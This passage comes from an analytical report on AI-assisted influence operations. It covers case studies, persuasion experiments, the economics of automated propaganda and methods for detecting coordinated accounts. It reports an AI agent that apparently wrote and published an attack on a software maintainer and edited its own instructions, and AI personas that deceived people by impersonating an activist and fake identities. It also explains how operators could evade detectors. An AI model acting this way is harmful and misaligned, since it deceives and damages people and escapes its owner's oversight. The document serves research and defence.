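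Anthropic put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because matching videos appeared on several channels across the three platforms. That rating looks too high, since Anthropic couldn't identify the channels that published the full output and found no evidence of a wider audience. The intended viewers, rural Awami League supporters, are arguably one community, and an operation that stays within one community on several platforms is Category Two.

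The operator also may not have worked entirely alone. Anthropic attributes the operation to a single actor but quotes "internal communications", and other people may have owned some of the channels. The political motive is an inference from the content, which consistently took the party's side, but a livestreamer with loyal partisan viewers would also have a financial reason to take that side. Some stories suited India's interests too, but Anthropic found no evidence that any state directed or funded them.

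### An exile movement's shared AI agent

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exile group that opposes both Iran's government and the supporters of its former monarchy. Anthropic linked a network of Claude users to the MEK and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of these users worked for the NCRI's official media outlets.

They ran an AI agent on a shared platform called "Viktor". An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and stored memory. Each workspace had its own memory files, to which users gradually added instructions, such as which words to avoid and which sources to trust. The agent could then keep producing content without someone directing every session.

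The network also impersonated a real activist. Its members had the agent clone his personal Telegram account, read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and reply as him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The network analyzed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

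Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale. That is reasonable for its reach but a poor guide to its harm, because the scale doesn't measure the damage that collecting personal information can do. The network scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Someone in Iran who confides in a trusted activist may also reveal opinions or friendships that would be dangerous if the network's files leaked.

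The network's public work was more conventional. It made AI avatars that looked like average Iranians to promote a ten-point plan by the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi. It also ran Instagram accounts whose first posts left out the MEK's name, so they looked like neutral news. Its content replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

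### How a shared file replaces daily orders

The MEK's propaganda once needed closer supervision, if a former member is right. Hassan Heyrani told The Intercept (2020) that a team from the group's political wing ran a supposed commentator called Heshmat Alavi and wrote whatever their commanders told them to. Whoever ran the Alavi account later admitted that no real person had that name, but said it was an activist's pseudonym.

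With a shared agent, a manager doesn't have to repeat the same orders to every writer:

1. Someone writes standing instructions. One user in the MEK-aligned network loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse.
2. The agent loads these instructions at the start of each session, whoever is using it.
3. A user asks for a post and gets one that already follows the political line, even if that user has never spoken to the person who wrote the instructions.
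4. When the line changes, someone edits the file or passes a new version to the other workspaces, and later posts follow it.

A manager who sends ten writers one instruction each per day produces 300 messages in a month, and any of them might leak. A shared file might need three or four edits in the same period. With the file, the manager has about as much control but leaves less evidence of it.

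The MEK-aligned network used people to judge whether finished posts were good enough and to respond to events that a file's author hadn't foreseen, because a file can't do either. A committee approved content, and correctors sent drafts to managers for review. Anthropic's general observation that people with a central setup never needed to coordinate, or even know one another, therefore only partly fits this network.

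The committee, the users' references to the MEK's leadership and their repeated phrase "per our contract" make central control look likely. Anthropic also thought it likely but couldn't verify how far it went. The users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. They applied the same playbook in every workspace, but leaders may have imposed it, or one enthusiast may have written it and colleagues copied it. A record of who edited the files, and whether the edits followed decisions by the leadership, would be better evidence.

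The method also doesn't show whether a government is involved. The operation that Anthropic attributed to officials in the United Arab Emirates used a doctrine file in the same way across hundreds of sessions.

### Cyborg propaganda

Posts based on shared instructions can also reach the public through real supporters' own accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified people post AI-written versions of a message chosen by an organizer. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates influence campaigns, uses the same term, though three of its authors also worked on the earlier paper.

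An organizer starts with a directive, such as "oppose the tax bill." A language model rewrites it for each supporter, drawing on that person's background and past posts. Supporters approve their versions in an app and post them. Software then tracks which versions do well so the organizer can adjust the next directive. The organizer can also let AI find divisive issues and draft the directives.

Kunst and colleagues compare four kinds of campaign by whether the people are real and who writes the words. Botnets and troll farms both use fake identities, but botnets automate the text and troll farms use human writers. In grassroots action, real people write their own posts. Cyborg propaganda combines real people with automated text, which removes the identical wording that used to reveal organized campaigns.

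Writing posts with AI costs almost nothing, but finding people to post them is still expensive. Campaigns therefore have a reason to ask supporters about the political leanings of their friends, relatives and neighbors. They can match the answers against voter registers, all without those people's consent.

Kunst and colleagues say that the system already exists, but they have better evidence for its separate parts than for the whole. They cite the marketing of Greenfly, a company that offers to "synchronize an army of advocates", and treat it as a claim about capabilities rather than proof of use. They also cite leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy that describe psychological profiling and mass production of content, which is different from recruiting real supporters to post it. LogiVote is a closer match because it writes a unique comment for each user to post from their own account.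 It has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. None of this evidence shows how many supporters took part or how many people read their posts.

### Emails against a California air-quality plan

One documented campaign comes close to cyborg propaganda, although it targeted a regulator. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 of the comments opposing the plan came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. Canary Media reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, and that the board rejected the plan by seven votes to five.

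The emails fit the description of cyborg propaganda well if the supposed senders read them and agreed to send them. Otherwise, someone used those people's identities without such agreement, which is closer to forgery. Environmental and public health advocates have asked state and local officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

It's also unclear whether the emails changed the result. One different vote would have produced a tie, but board members could have opposed the plan for other reasons. If the emails did change the result, there would be a good case for rating the campaign Category Six, which none of the state operations that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026 reached.

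### Are the supporters being used?

Cyborg propaganda is easier to defend than its name suggests. Supporters choose to take part and can change the text before they post it. It can help people who write poorly express opinions they already hold. Dissidents in an authoritarian country could all post at once, making it harder for the government to single anyone out. Kunst and colleagues compare this to a labor union, because people whom platforms ignore individually may get attention together.

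When a campaign uses AI to reword one message for many real supporters to post, critics mainly object that readers think they are hearing from independent citizens, when a hidden organizer chose the message. A rule against fake accounts wouldn't cover such a campaign, because it doesn't mislead anyone about how many people are posting or who they are. Readers can often recognize a party's talking points from the repeated wording, but software that varies the words to hide the organizer removes that clue. That is a good reason to treat the campaign as astroturfing, even if every participant is sincere.

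Kunst and colleagues set four conditions for a tool to empower its users. Poorly funded groups must be able to get it on roughly the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who is behind a directive and who paid for it. They must also be able to make substantial changes to the text. The tool's operator must be identifiable and follow the disclosure rules for political spending.

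They conclude that commercial tools fail all four conditions. Their argument about access is the least convincing, because they also say that AI has made these systems cheap to build, so a local campaign group could presumably build one too. But an organizer who stayed hidden would still deceive the tool's readers.

### Extremist communities

Extremist communities may not need an app or a shared file, because their members already agree on whom to attack. With an image generator, each member of a group like Reconquista Germanica could make new pictures in response to the day's news, so the group wouldn't need a shared image database. It would still need someone to choose a target and a time.

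AI-made hate content can attract viewers, as the TikTok videos of violence against migrants did. But some of the people who posted those videos earned money, so the videos are poor evidence of what committed extremists do with AI.

Kunst and colleagues expect coordination tools to favor passionate extremes for now, because the tools depend on willing participants. They also note that fringe movements have few members and that too much posting could turn the majority against them. An extremist group could invent personas to make up for its lack of members, but this wouldn't make its message more popular.

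### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. The account belonged to an AI agent running on software called OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. Willison (2026) reports that a reply from the account linked to a blog post attacking Shambaugh.

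The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, quotes the owner describing the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the owner's messages to the agent were a few words long, and when it reported comments, the owner typically replied "you respond, dont ask me".

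A personality file gave the agent more detailed direction, much as the memory files did in the MEK-aligned network. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down", and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the owner didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance the agent wrote and published the attack without direction. He puts the chance that the owner ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the owner could have sent it an instruction at any point. The owner's denial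 is weak evidence, because anyone facing public anger has a reason to blame the machine.

The account identified itself as an AI agent and attacked one person over a software dispute, so this wasn't an influence operation in the usual sense. But it is a problem for threat models that start from an actor's aim, because the owner's stated aim of fixing bugs doesn't suggest an attack on someone's reputation. If an equally inattentive owner gave an agent a political cause, the agent might attack journalists or candidates without anyone planning it, though one case isn't enough to estimate how likely that is.

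### How much command each case needed

| Case | Who set the line | Who checked each item | What could run without new orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi news factory | The operator, mostly in advance | Apparently nobody | Writing batches and publishing scheduled videos |
| MEK-aligned network | Whoever wrote the memory files | Committee and managers, at least for some content | Much of the drafting |
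| Cyborg propaganda | The organizer, for each campaign message | Each supporter | Rewording, and sometimes drafting directives |
| Extremist community | Shared beliefs, sometimes leaders | Usually nobody | Most of it, except attacks at an agreed time |
| Matplotlib agent | The owner, and possibly the agent through its own edits | Probably nobody | Almost everything |

The Bangladeshi operator and the agent's owner both gave most of their instructions in advance, so banning or stopping them may not stop the content at once. For example, any videos already in the YouTube queue could have continued to appear after Anthropic banned the Bangladeshi operator's accounts. A cyborg campaign would probably lose direction sooner without its organizer, unless AI was also drafting the directives.

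States can automate their work in the same ways, but their operators usually have to report to someone, which can leave revealing paperwork, as in the Dark Clark and UAE cases. The MEK-aligned network left some similar evidence in its references to contracts and committees. A person who works alone has no superior, so investigators may never find such documents.

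## What AI adds for a small actor

The operator in Bangladesh could have invented 1,500 headlines without Claude, given enough time. Judging AI's uplift therefore means comparing the result with what the same person would have managed without it. Anthropic considers uplift in speed, scale and depth, but often has to judge it rather than measure it. For example, it reports that Claude took the output of single employees at Russian state media "well beyond what they could produce unaided", but doesn't say how much they produced before.

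Small actors could do more before language models than people tend to assume. They could copy other people's articles, run them through free translation software, take pictures from the web and buy fake accounts in bulk. How much AI adds depends on what an actor could already do. A ministry that already employs translators gains little from machine translation, but the same tool lets someone in Sri Lanka write for British pensioners.

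### The bottleneck formula

AI speeds up some parts of an operation more than others, and the slow parts limit the total gain. If producing content takes up a share f of the work, and AI makes it s times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Under Amdahl's law, the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the share of time that part takes. If AI makes production 20 times faster, an organization that spends 30% of its time on production, and the rest on managing staff, running accounts and cultivating editors, gets 1.4 times as much done. Someone who runs a video channel alone and spends 90% of the time on production gets 6.9 times as much done. These figures are illustrative, since none of the investigations timed real operators.

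| Share of work that is production | Speedup if production is 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

The one-person channel gains more than a large organization in relative terms but less in absolute terms. An organization of 100 people that becomes 1.4 times as productive gains the equivalent of 40 workers, while the channel gains about six. Unlike the channel, Rally Forge and the German activists probably spent more effort on accounts and recruitment than on writing, so their f would have been low.

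The formula misleads when AI makes something possible for the first time. If the man in Pakistan really knew too little English to understand his own posts, he couldn't have written them at all without AI, so its effect can't be expressed as a multiple.

It also understates what organizations gain if AI helps with their other work. State operators used Claude for staff contracts in Bangui and doctrine manuals in Iran. In the example above, AI does not speed up such work. If AI also makes another 40% of the organization's work three times faster, the overall speedup rises from 1.4 to 2.2.

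### Planning, language and production

In planning, AI probably helps organizations more than it helps individuals. Anthropic found operators using Claude for target databases and ministerial portfolios, work that would otherwise need "a staffed program office". Someone who runs one Facebook page doesn't have to do that work. Even in Bangui, though, the operator's reused templates suggested that most of the planning had happened before anyone used Claude.

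AI offers small actors a clearer gain in language. The site owners in Veles could have used free translation software in 2016 but still copied American articles, presumably because machine translations read badly. Language models write fluently, but their text can still show a lack of local knowledge, as the Burke Institute's odd name for Germany's government did.

Operators now use AI for editing and layout as well as writing. LKM's software prompted Claude for finished web pages of an exact length, with three or four links to other articles on the site. It also had Claude add political angles to stories that had none. But no single model does everything. Claude doesn't generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator used it to write image prompts and probably pasted them into another company's model. Combining models this way takes some time and skill, which is one reason people buy tutorials.

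### Personas and software

Someone running many personas used to have to remember who each invented person was. A stored record can now hold these details, as in the unnamed service that Anthropic banned in 2025. But a persona also needs an account, and AI hasn't lowered the price of the phone numbers or SIM cards used to open one.

AI's help with writing software may be the larger change, at least for people who can't program. The technology company that Anthropic linked to the Malaysian platform could presumably have hired programmers instead of using Claude. The Bangladeshi operator's home-made program is a better example of what a person without staff could gain. Anthropic also found one operator preparing a course on such methods, which would spare students from working them out themselves.

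### Small models on ordinary hardware

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own services for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. They can't do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether models small enough for consumer hardware can play political personas convincingly.

The test covered versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 30 billion parameters, along with Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. Olejnik wrote eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right voice. Each model replied in each persona to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The models answered the original post in one round and a comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other, producing 11,520 replies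 in total.

A Qwen model, also running locally, graded the replies. Average scores for staying in character were around 4 to 4.4 out of 5, and the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. None of the models refused any request. Argument made the far-left and far-right personas more extreme. Depending on the model, the share of strongly ideological replies rose from 42–64% in the first round to 69–85% in the second.

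This is good evidence that a small actor can generate political comments without any AI company watching, but weaker evidence for a working propaganda factory. One of the four models being tested graded the replies, and no human scored them. The lack of refusals is also less surprising because the prompts asked for opinionated replies, not something like invented reports of ballot fraud. Olejnik says an automated system would also need memory, rules for deciding when to act and connections to real platforms. The experiment didn't test those, or whether the replies persuaded anyone. But the models date from 2025 and people can now download better ones, so the scores are best read as a minimum.

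### Conversation

Small actors struggled to scale up conversation because one person can argue with only a few people at a time. Conversation is also more persuasive than posting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Conversations moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

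Tailoring the argument to the individual made it less than one point more persuasive, so an operator without voter files or psychological profiles loses little persuasive power. The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

With help from a second model, a small open model could match a much larger one. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, when the second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with study participants. A lone operator could easily get the small model but would struggle to get the second model or the data.

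Measuring uplift requires a comparison with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using typed conversations about British policy.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
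| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The first row is the relevant baseline for most lone operators. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, while an ordinary person moved it by about 5, so AI was nearly three times as persuasive.

Most of AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, so an operator willing to lie has no obvious disadvantage.

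In covert work, a 294-word answer that arrives instantly doesn't look like a person typed it. An operator who wants a persona to pass as human has to slow the AI down and lose much of its advantage. Even so, the slowed-down AI moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as an ordinary person did, and one operator could run many such conversations at once.

The participants had agreed to take part, and half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or longer. An operator would have to find strangers willing to do the same without pay. The MEK-aligned network got around this problem by impersonating an activist whose contacts already trusted him. Most of the effect on opinion in the study had also faded when the researchers checked again 5 to 10 months later.

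### What a reply costs

In 2023 the researcher Micah Musser modeled the economics of AI propaganda as a choice between paying people to write and paying them to check what a model has written. Prices from 2023 are now history, but the same choice is easy to work out again:

cost per usable reply = (cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders £12 an hour in the 2026 study. At that wage, a short reply that takes 95 seconds to write costs about 32p. An AI draft is assumed to take 15 seconds to check, which costs 5p, and to cost a tenth of a penny to generate. If half the drafts are usable, each usable reply costs about 10p, a saving of two-thirds. AI stays cheaper as long as at least about one draft in six is usable.

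Nearly all of the remaining cost is the checker's wage. An operator who skips checking pays roughly 1/300 as much per reply as for human writing. The Bangladeshi operator apparently skipped it, while the MEK-aligned network kept a committee to approve content. A careless individual has a cost advantage because an operation with a boss or a reputation can't drop its checkers so easily.

AI saves less money where wages are low. At £1.20 an hour, AI with checking saves about 2p per reply instead of 21p, so an employer has less reason to replace staff.

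### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, also the source of Olejnik's threads. Users there award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. Some replies drew only on the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, which users award to replies that change their view.

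| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using the poster's inferred traits | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The ethical failure was serious. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They could have asked the moderators, who say they have helped other researchers. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers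 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. It also reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand but could not enforce them.

The deception also makes the results harder to interpret. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. About 43% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have. The ordinary users presumably told the truth about themselves more often. Some of the gap between 3% and 18% may therefore be due to lying, and a human who lied might have closed part of it.

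The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If posters were more likely to delete a post when nobody had convinced them, the reported success rates are too high.

The accounts also needed no followers, because the forum has almost four million users and the people who post there are asking strangers to argue with them. An operator would find few other audiences so willing to listen.

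### Simulated campaigns

IO Factory, a simulator built by Olejnik and colleagues, avoids these ethical problems because its audience is artificial. Language models play 10,000 ordinary users on an imitation social network. In the campaign runs, they also play 1,000 hidden operators guided by an AI manager. The researchers paired each campaign run with a baseline run without the operators or manager, and repeated each comparison 13 times.

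They report the result as "lift", which is how much further opinion moved toward the campaign's goal than in the baseline run, on a scale from 0 to 10. The lift was 0.13 for both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions.

Those numbers depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a simulated user sees a relevant post, the program multiplies a model's rating of the post's persuasiveness by the user's trust in the source and several other weights, then shifts the user's opinion by the result. So some movement is almost certain once enough users see the campaign. The campaign also had one operator for every ten users, which in a country of 50 million adults would mean five million fake accounts. Olejnik and colleagues say that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

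The simulation doesn't measure uplift either, because it compares an AI-run campaign only with no campaign. Measuring what AI adds would require a third set of runs, with operators as few and as slow as human staff.

### Distribution

Operators still depend on others to reach an audience. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, for example in an operation it called "Fish Food". It concluded that AI content wasn't the decisive factor and that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main driver of engagement. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since posts in a batch can differ in subject and quality, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In a Cambodian romance scam from the same report, targeted advertisements seem to have driven engagement.

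Anthropic likewise found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no engagement from real people, partly because some of its bans came early.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* gives a general reason to expect such results. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. AI's nearly threefold advantage over ordinary people in conversation is large for a difference in persuasiveness, but far smaller than the thousandfold difference in audience between a page with 200 followers and one with 200,000.

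Even someone who controls a chatbot can struggle to get a subject into its conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot and paid them to start at least ten conversations a week. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After five weeks, only a third of that group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention, and the group's overall opinion barely changed.

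Cheap production helps with distribution in one way, by allowing more attempts. Suppose one video in 50 takes off, whoever makes it. A creator who makes ten videos a month has an 18% chance of at least one success. If AI raises the output to 69 videos, the 6.9-fold gain from the formula, the chance rises to 75%. This works best on platforms that recommend videos to strangers, where AI-made channels have drawn millions of views. But if every creator does the same, viewers won't have 6.9 times as many hours to watch, so each video's chance of success will fall and much of the gain will disappear.

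### What has become cheap

| Stage | What AI has changed for a small actor | What is still scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Cheap advice and paperwork, which many small actors hardly need | Judgment about what will catch on |
| Language | Fluent text in many languages at almost no cost | Local knowledge |
| Production | Text almost free, video cheap | Time to check it |
| Personas | Cheap biographies, faces and consistent voices | Accounts that last and have followers |
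| Software | Custom tools without hiring a programmer | Time to maintain them |
| Conversation | Many at once, each more persuasive than an ordinary person's | People willing to talk |
| Distribution | More attempts | An audience |

AI therefore adds most for someone who already has an audience but couldn't produce much content for it, such as the owner of a large partisan page or a person who buys one. It adds least for a newcomer with no followers on a platform that doesn't recommend strangers' posts.

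AI may also make smaller audiences worth targeting. Anthropic observes that in hacking, AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so once-marginal targets become worthwhile. The same is probably true of influence operations aimed at a council election or at speakers of a small language. It was rarely worth hiring a writer to influence 5,000 voters, but it could be worth an evening with a chatbot for an operator who already belongs to the local Facebook group.

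## Detecting campaigns without a central operator

Now that AI can reword every post, investigators can't count on finding copied text. An operation with a central operator tends to leave other traces in one place, such as an account at an AI company or a web server. When a hundred people act separately, each leaves a few traces, and there may be nothing to connect one person's traces to another's.

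| Method | What investigators examine | What they can learn | How diffuse actors escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' logs | Prompts, files, account details | Who the operator is and what they plan | Their requests look ordinary, or they use a model on their own computer |
| Web infrastructure | Domain registrations, hosting, page design | Which sites have a common owner | They post on platforms that millions of people use |
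| AI-text and bot classifiers | One account's posts and habits | How automated the account looks | They are real people, some of whom write with AI |
| Coordination networks | What many accounts share, and when | Which accounts behave unusually alike | They have a common aim but share different material |
| Tips | What reporters, insiders and other companies know | Names and sometimes motives | Nobody is watching them |

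### AI companies' logs

Anthropic trains its systems to recognize the planning and writing of a campaign. It also adds the patterns from each investigation to its automated detection, which can help it find other campaigns.

Users also reveal identifying details in conversation. The Iranian operators whom Anthropic banned used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in their conversations. A creator who works alone may have nothing as revealing to mention.

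AI providers' logs don't cover people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Olejnik suggests looking for personas that stay suspiciously consistent from one context to the next, but did not test this on real accounts.

### Shared websites and software

Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to LKM, the French advertising agency, because a single deployment hosted them all. The domains were registered from France within a ten-week period. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The shared deployment is stronger evidence of coordination than the shared subject, which unrelated sites might have covered on the same day.

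Shared websites also exposed an early network of AI-run accounts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Careless operators had let their software post these refusals. The search found 9,112 accounts, but about three-quarters of a sample of 100 were probably people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output.

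The researchers then noticed that some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which shared an IP address and dated from the same two days in February 2023. This led them to 1,140 accounts that they called "fox8", after one of the sites. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

YouTube creators don't have their own servers for investigators to examine, so DFRLab relied on publicly visible signs to link 26 AI-made news channels. Videos on one channel still carried another's branding. Several channels switched from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine at about the same time, and eight stopped posting at the same time and later resumed at the same time. The shared pause is the best evidence of a common operator. The branding could mean that one creator copied another, and separate creators who follow view counts might have changed subject when viewers'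 interests shifted.

### Classifiers for bots and AI text

A classifier scores one account at a time. Yang and Menczer tested the fox8 accounts with Botometer, a bot detector from Indiana University that uses over 1,000 features of an account. It identified almost none of the fox8 accounts, which looked human individually. Botometer had also been trained before ChatGPT was released.

OpenAI's AI-text classifier seemed more promising. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's posts and tested it on a set that was half fox8 accounts and half humans. It achieved an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it found every bot and flagged no humans. With the same cutoff, it labeled 815 (41%) of 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets as bots. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some innocent accounts scored highly because they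 had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

Newer tools combine more evidence. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a classifier that runs two AI-text detectors on all of an account's posts. It then combines summaries of the scores, such as the average and the share that are very high, with data on the account's behavior.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would show only who writes with AI. It would give high scores to sincere supporters who let an app reword a party's message and to people who use ChatGPT to correct their grammar, but low scores to Rally Forge's teenagers, whose scripted posts predate such tools.

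Posting rhythm is a separate clue, which researchers could study on Moltbook, a social network that launched in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. According to *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), it had over 25,000 agent accounts in its first archived week. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the regularity of each agent's posts to separate agents that ran on a schedule from those a human was steering. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check because it should have affected the two groups differently. After the restart, the share of posts from apparently autonomous agents changed as expected. But these agents had no reason to disguise their schedules.

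Covert accounts have a reason to look human, and some seem to be trying to. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X that are automated or misrepresent who runs them. Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their output and posted at a slower pace. More of the pro-Russia accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Most of the accounts still got very little engagement.

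Two Six deliberately did not attribute these accounts to either government, although people often call them state-linked, so volunteers or firms may run some of them. It counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase over the three years. This is mild evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as the swarms of collaborating agents that *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes. The evidence is only mild because Two Six's models found 83% of the relevant accounts on average, and the most lifelike accounts are presumably the easiest to miss.

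### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It will raise 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 11 will be correct.

share of alarms that are correct = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common fake accounts are to begin with. The table uses the same detector throughout.

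| Fake accounts per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

This problem does not show up in a test set that is half bots, which is one reason the OpenAI classifier looked so much better in the laboratory. Checking all 10,940 alarms in the middle row would take about 900 hours at five minutes per account.

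Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms correct. Adding a second test with the same error rates would raise the share to 90%, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes will often be related. For example, one test may flag a devoted party member who posts all day as automated, and the other may flag the same person as coordinated.

### How a coordination network works

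A coordination network is a map of which accounts behave alike. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general way to build one:

1. Choose a behavior that independent people would rarely share, such as using the same hashtags in the same order. Drop accounts that have posted too little to judge.
2. List what each account shared, and give rare items more weight than popular ones.
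3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest links.
5. Treat accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, as a cluster, and inspect it by hand.

Suppose six accounts all link to a popular news story. Accounts A, B and C also link to some of the same obscure pages. D, E and F each link to a page that nobody else shares.

| Account | News story | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | A page of its own |
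|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D, E and F | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weight of the item | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.95 |

The weights come from a standard formula:

weight = ln(1 + number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that shared the item)

The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If each account shares an item at most once:

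similarity = sum of squared weights of the items both accounts shared ÷ √(the same sum for everything the first account shared × the same sum for everything the second shared)

A has a similarity of 0.81 with both B and C, while B and C score 0.47 with each other. Every pair that includes D, E or F scores between 0.10 and 0.12, because these accounts have only the popular story in common with any other account.

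With a threshold of 0.5, A, B and C form a cluster, since B and C are both linked to A. With a threshold of 0.9 there would be no cluster, and with 0.1 all six accounts would form a single cluster.

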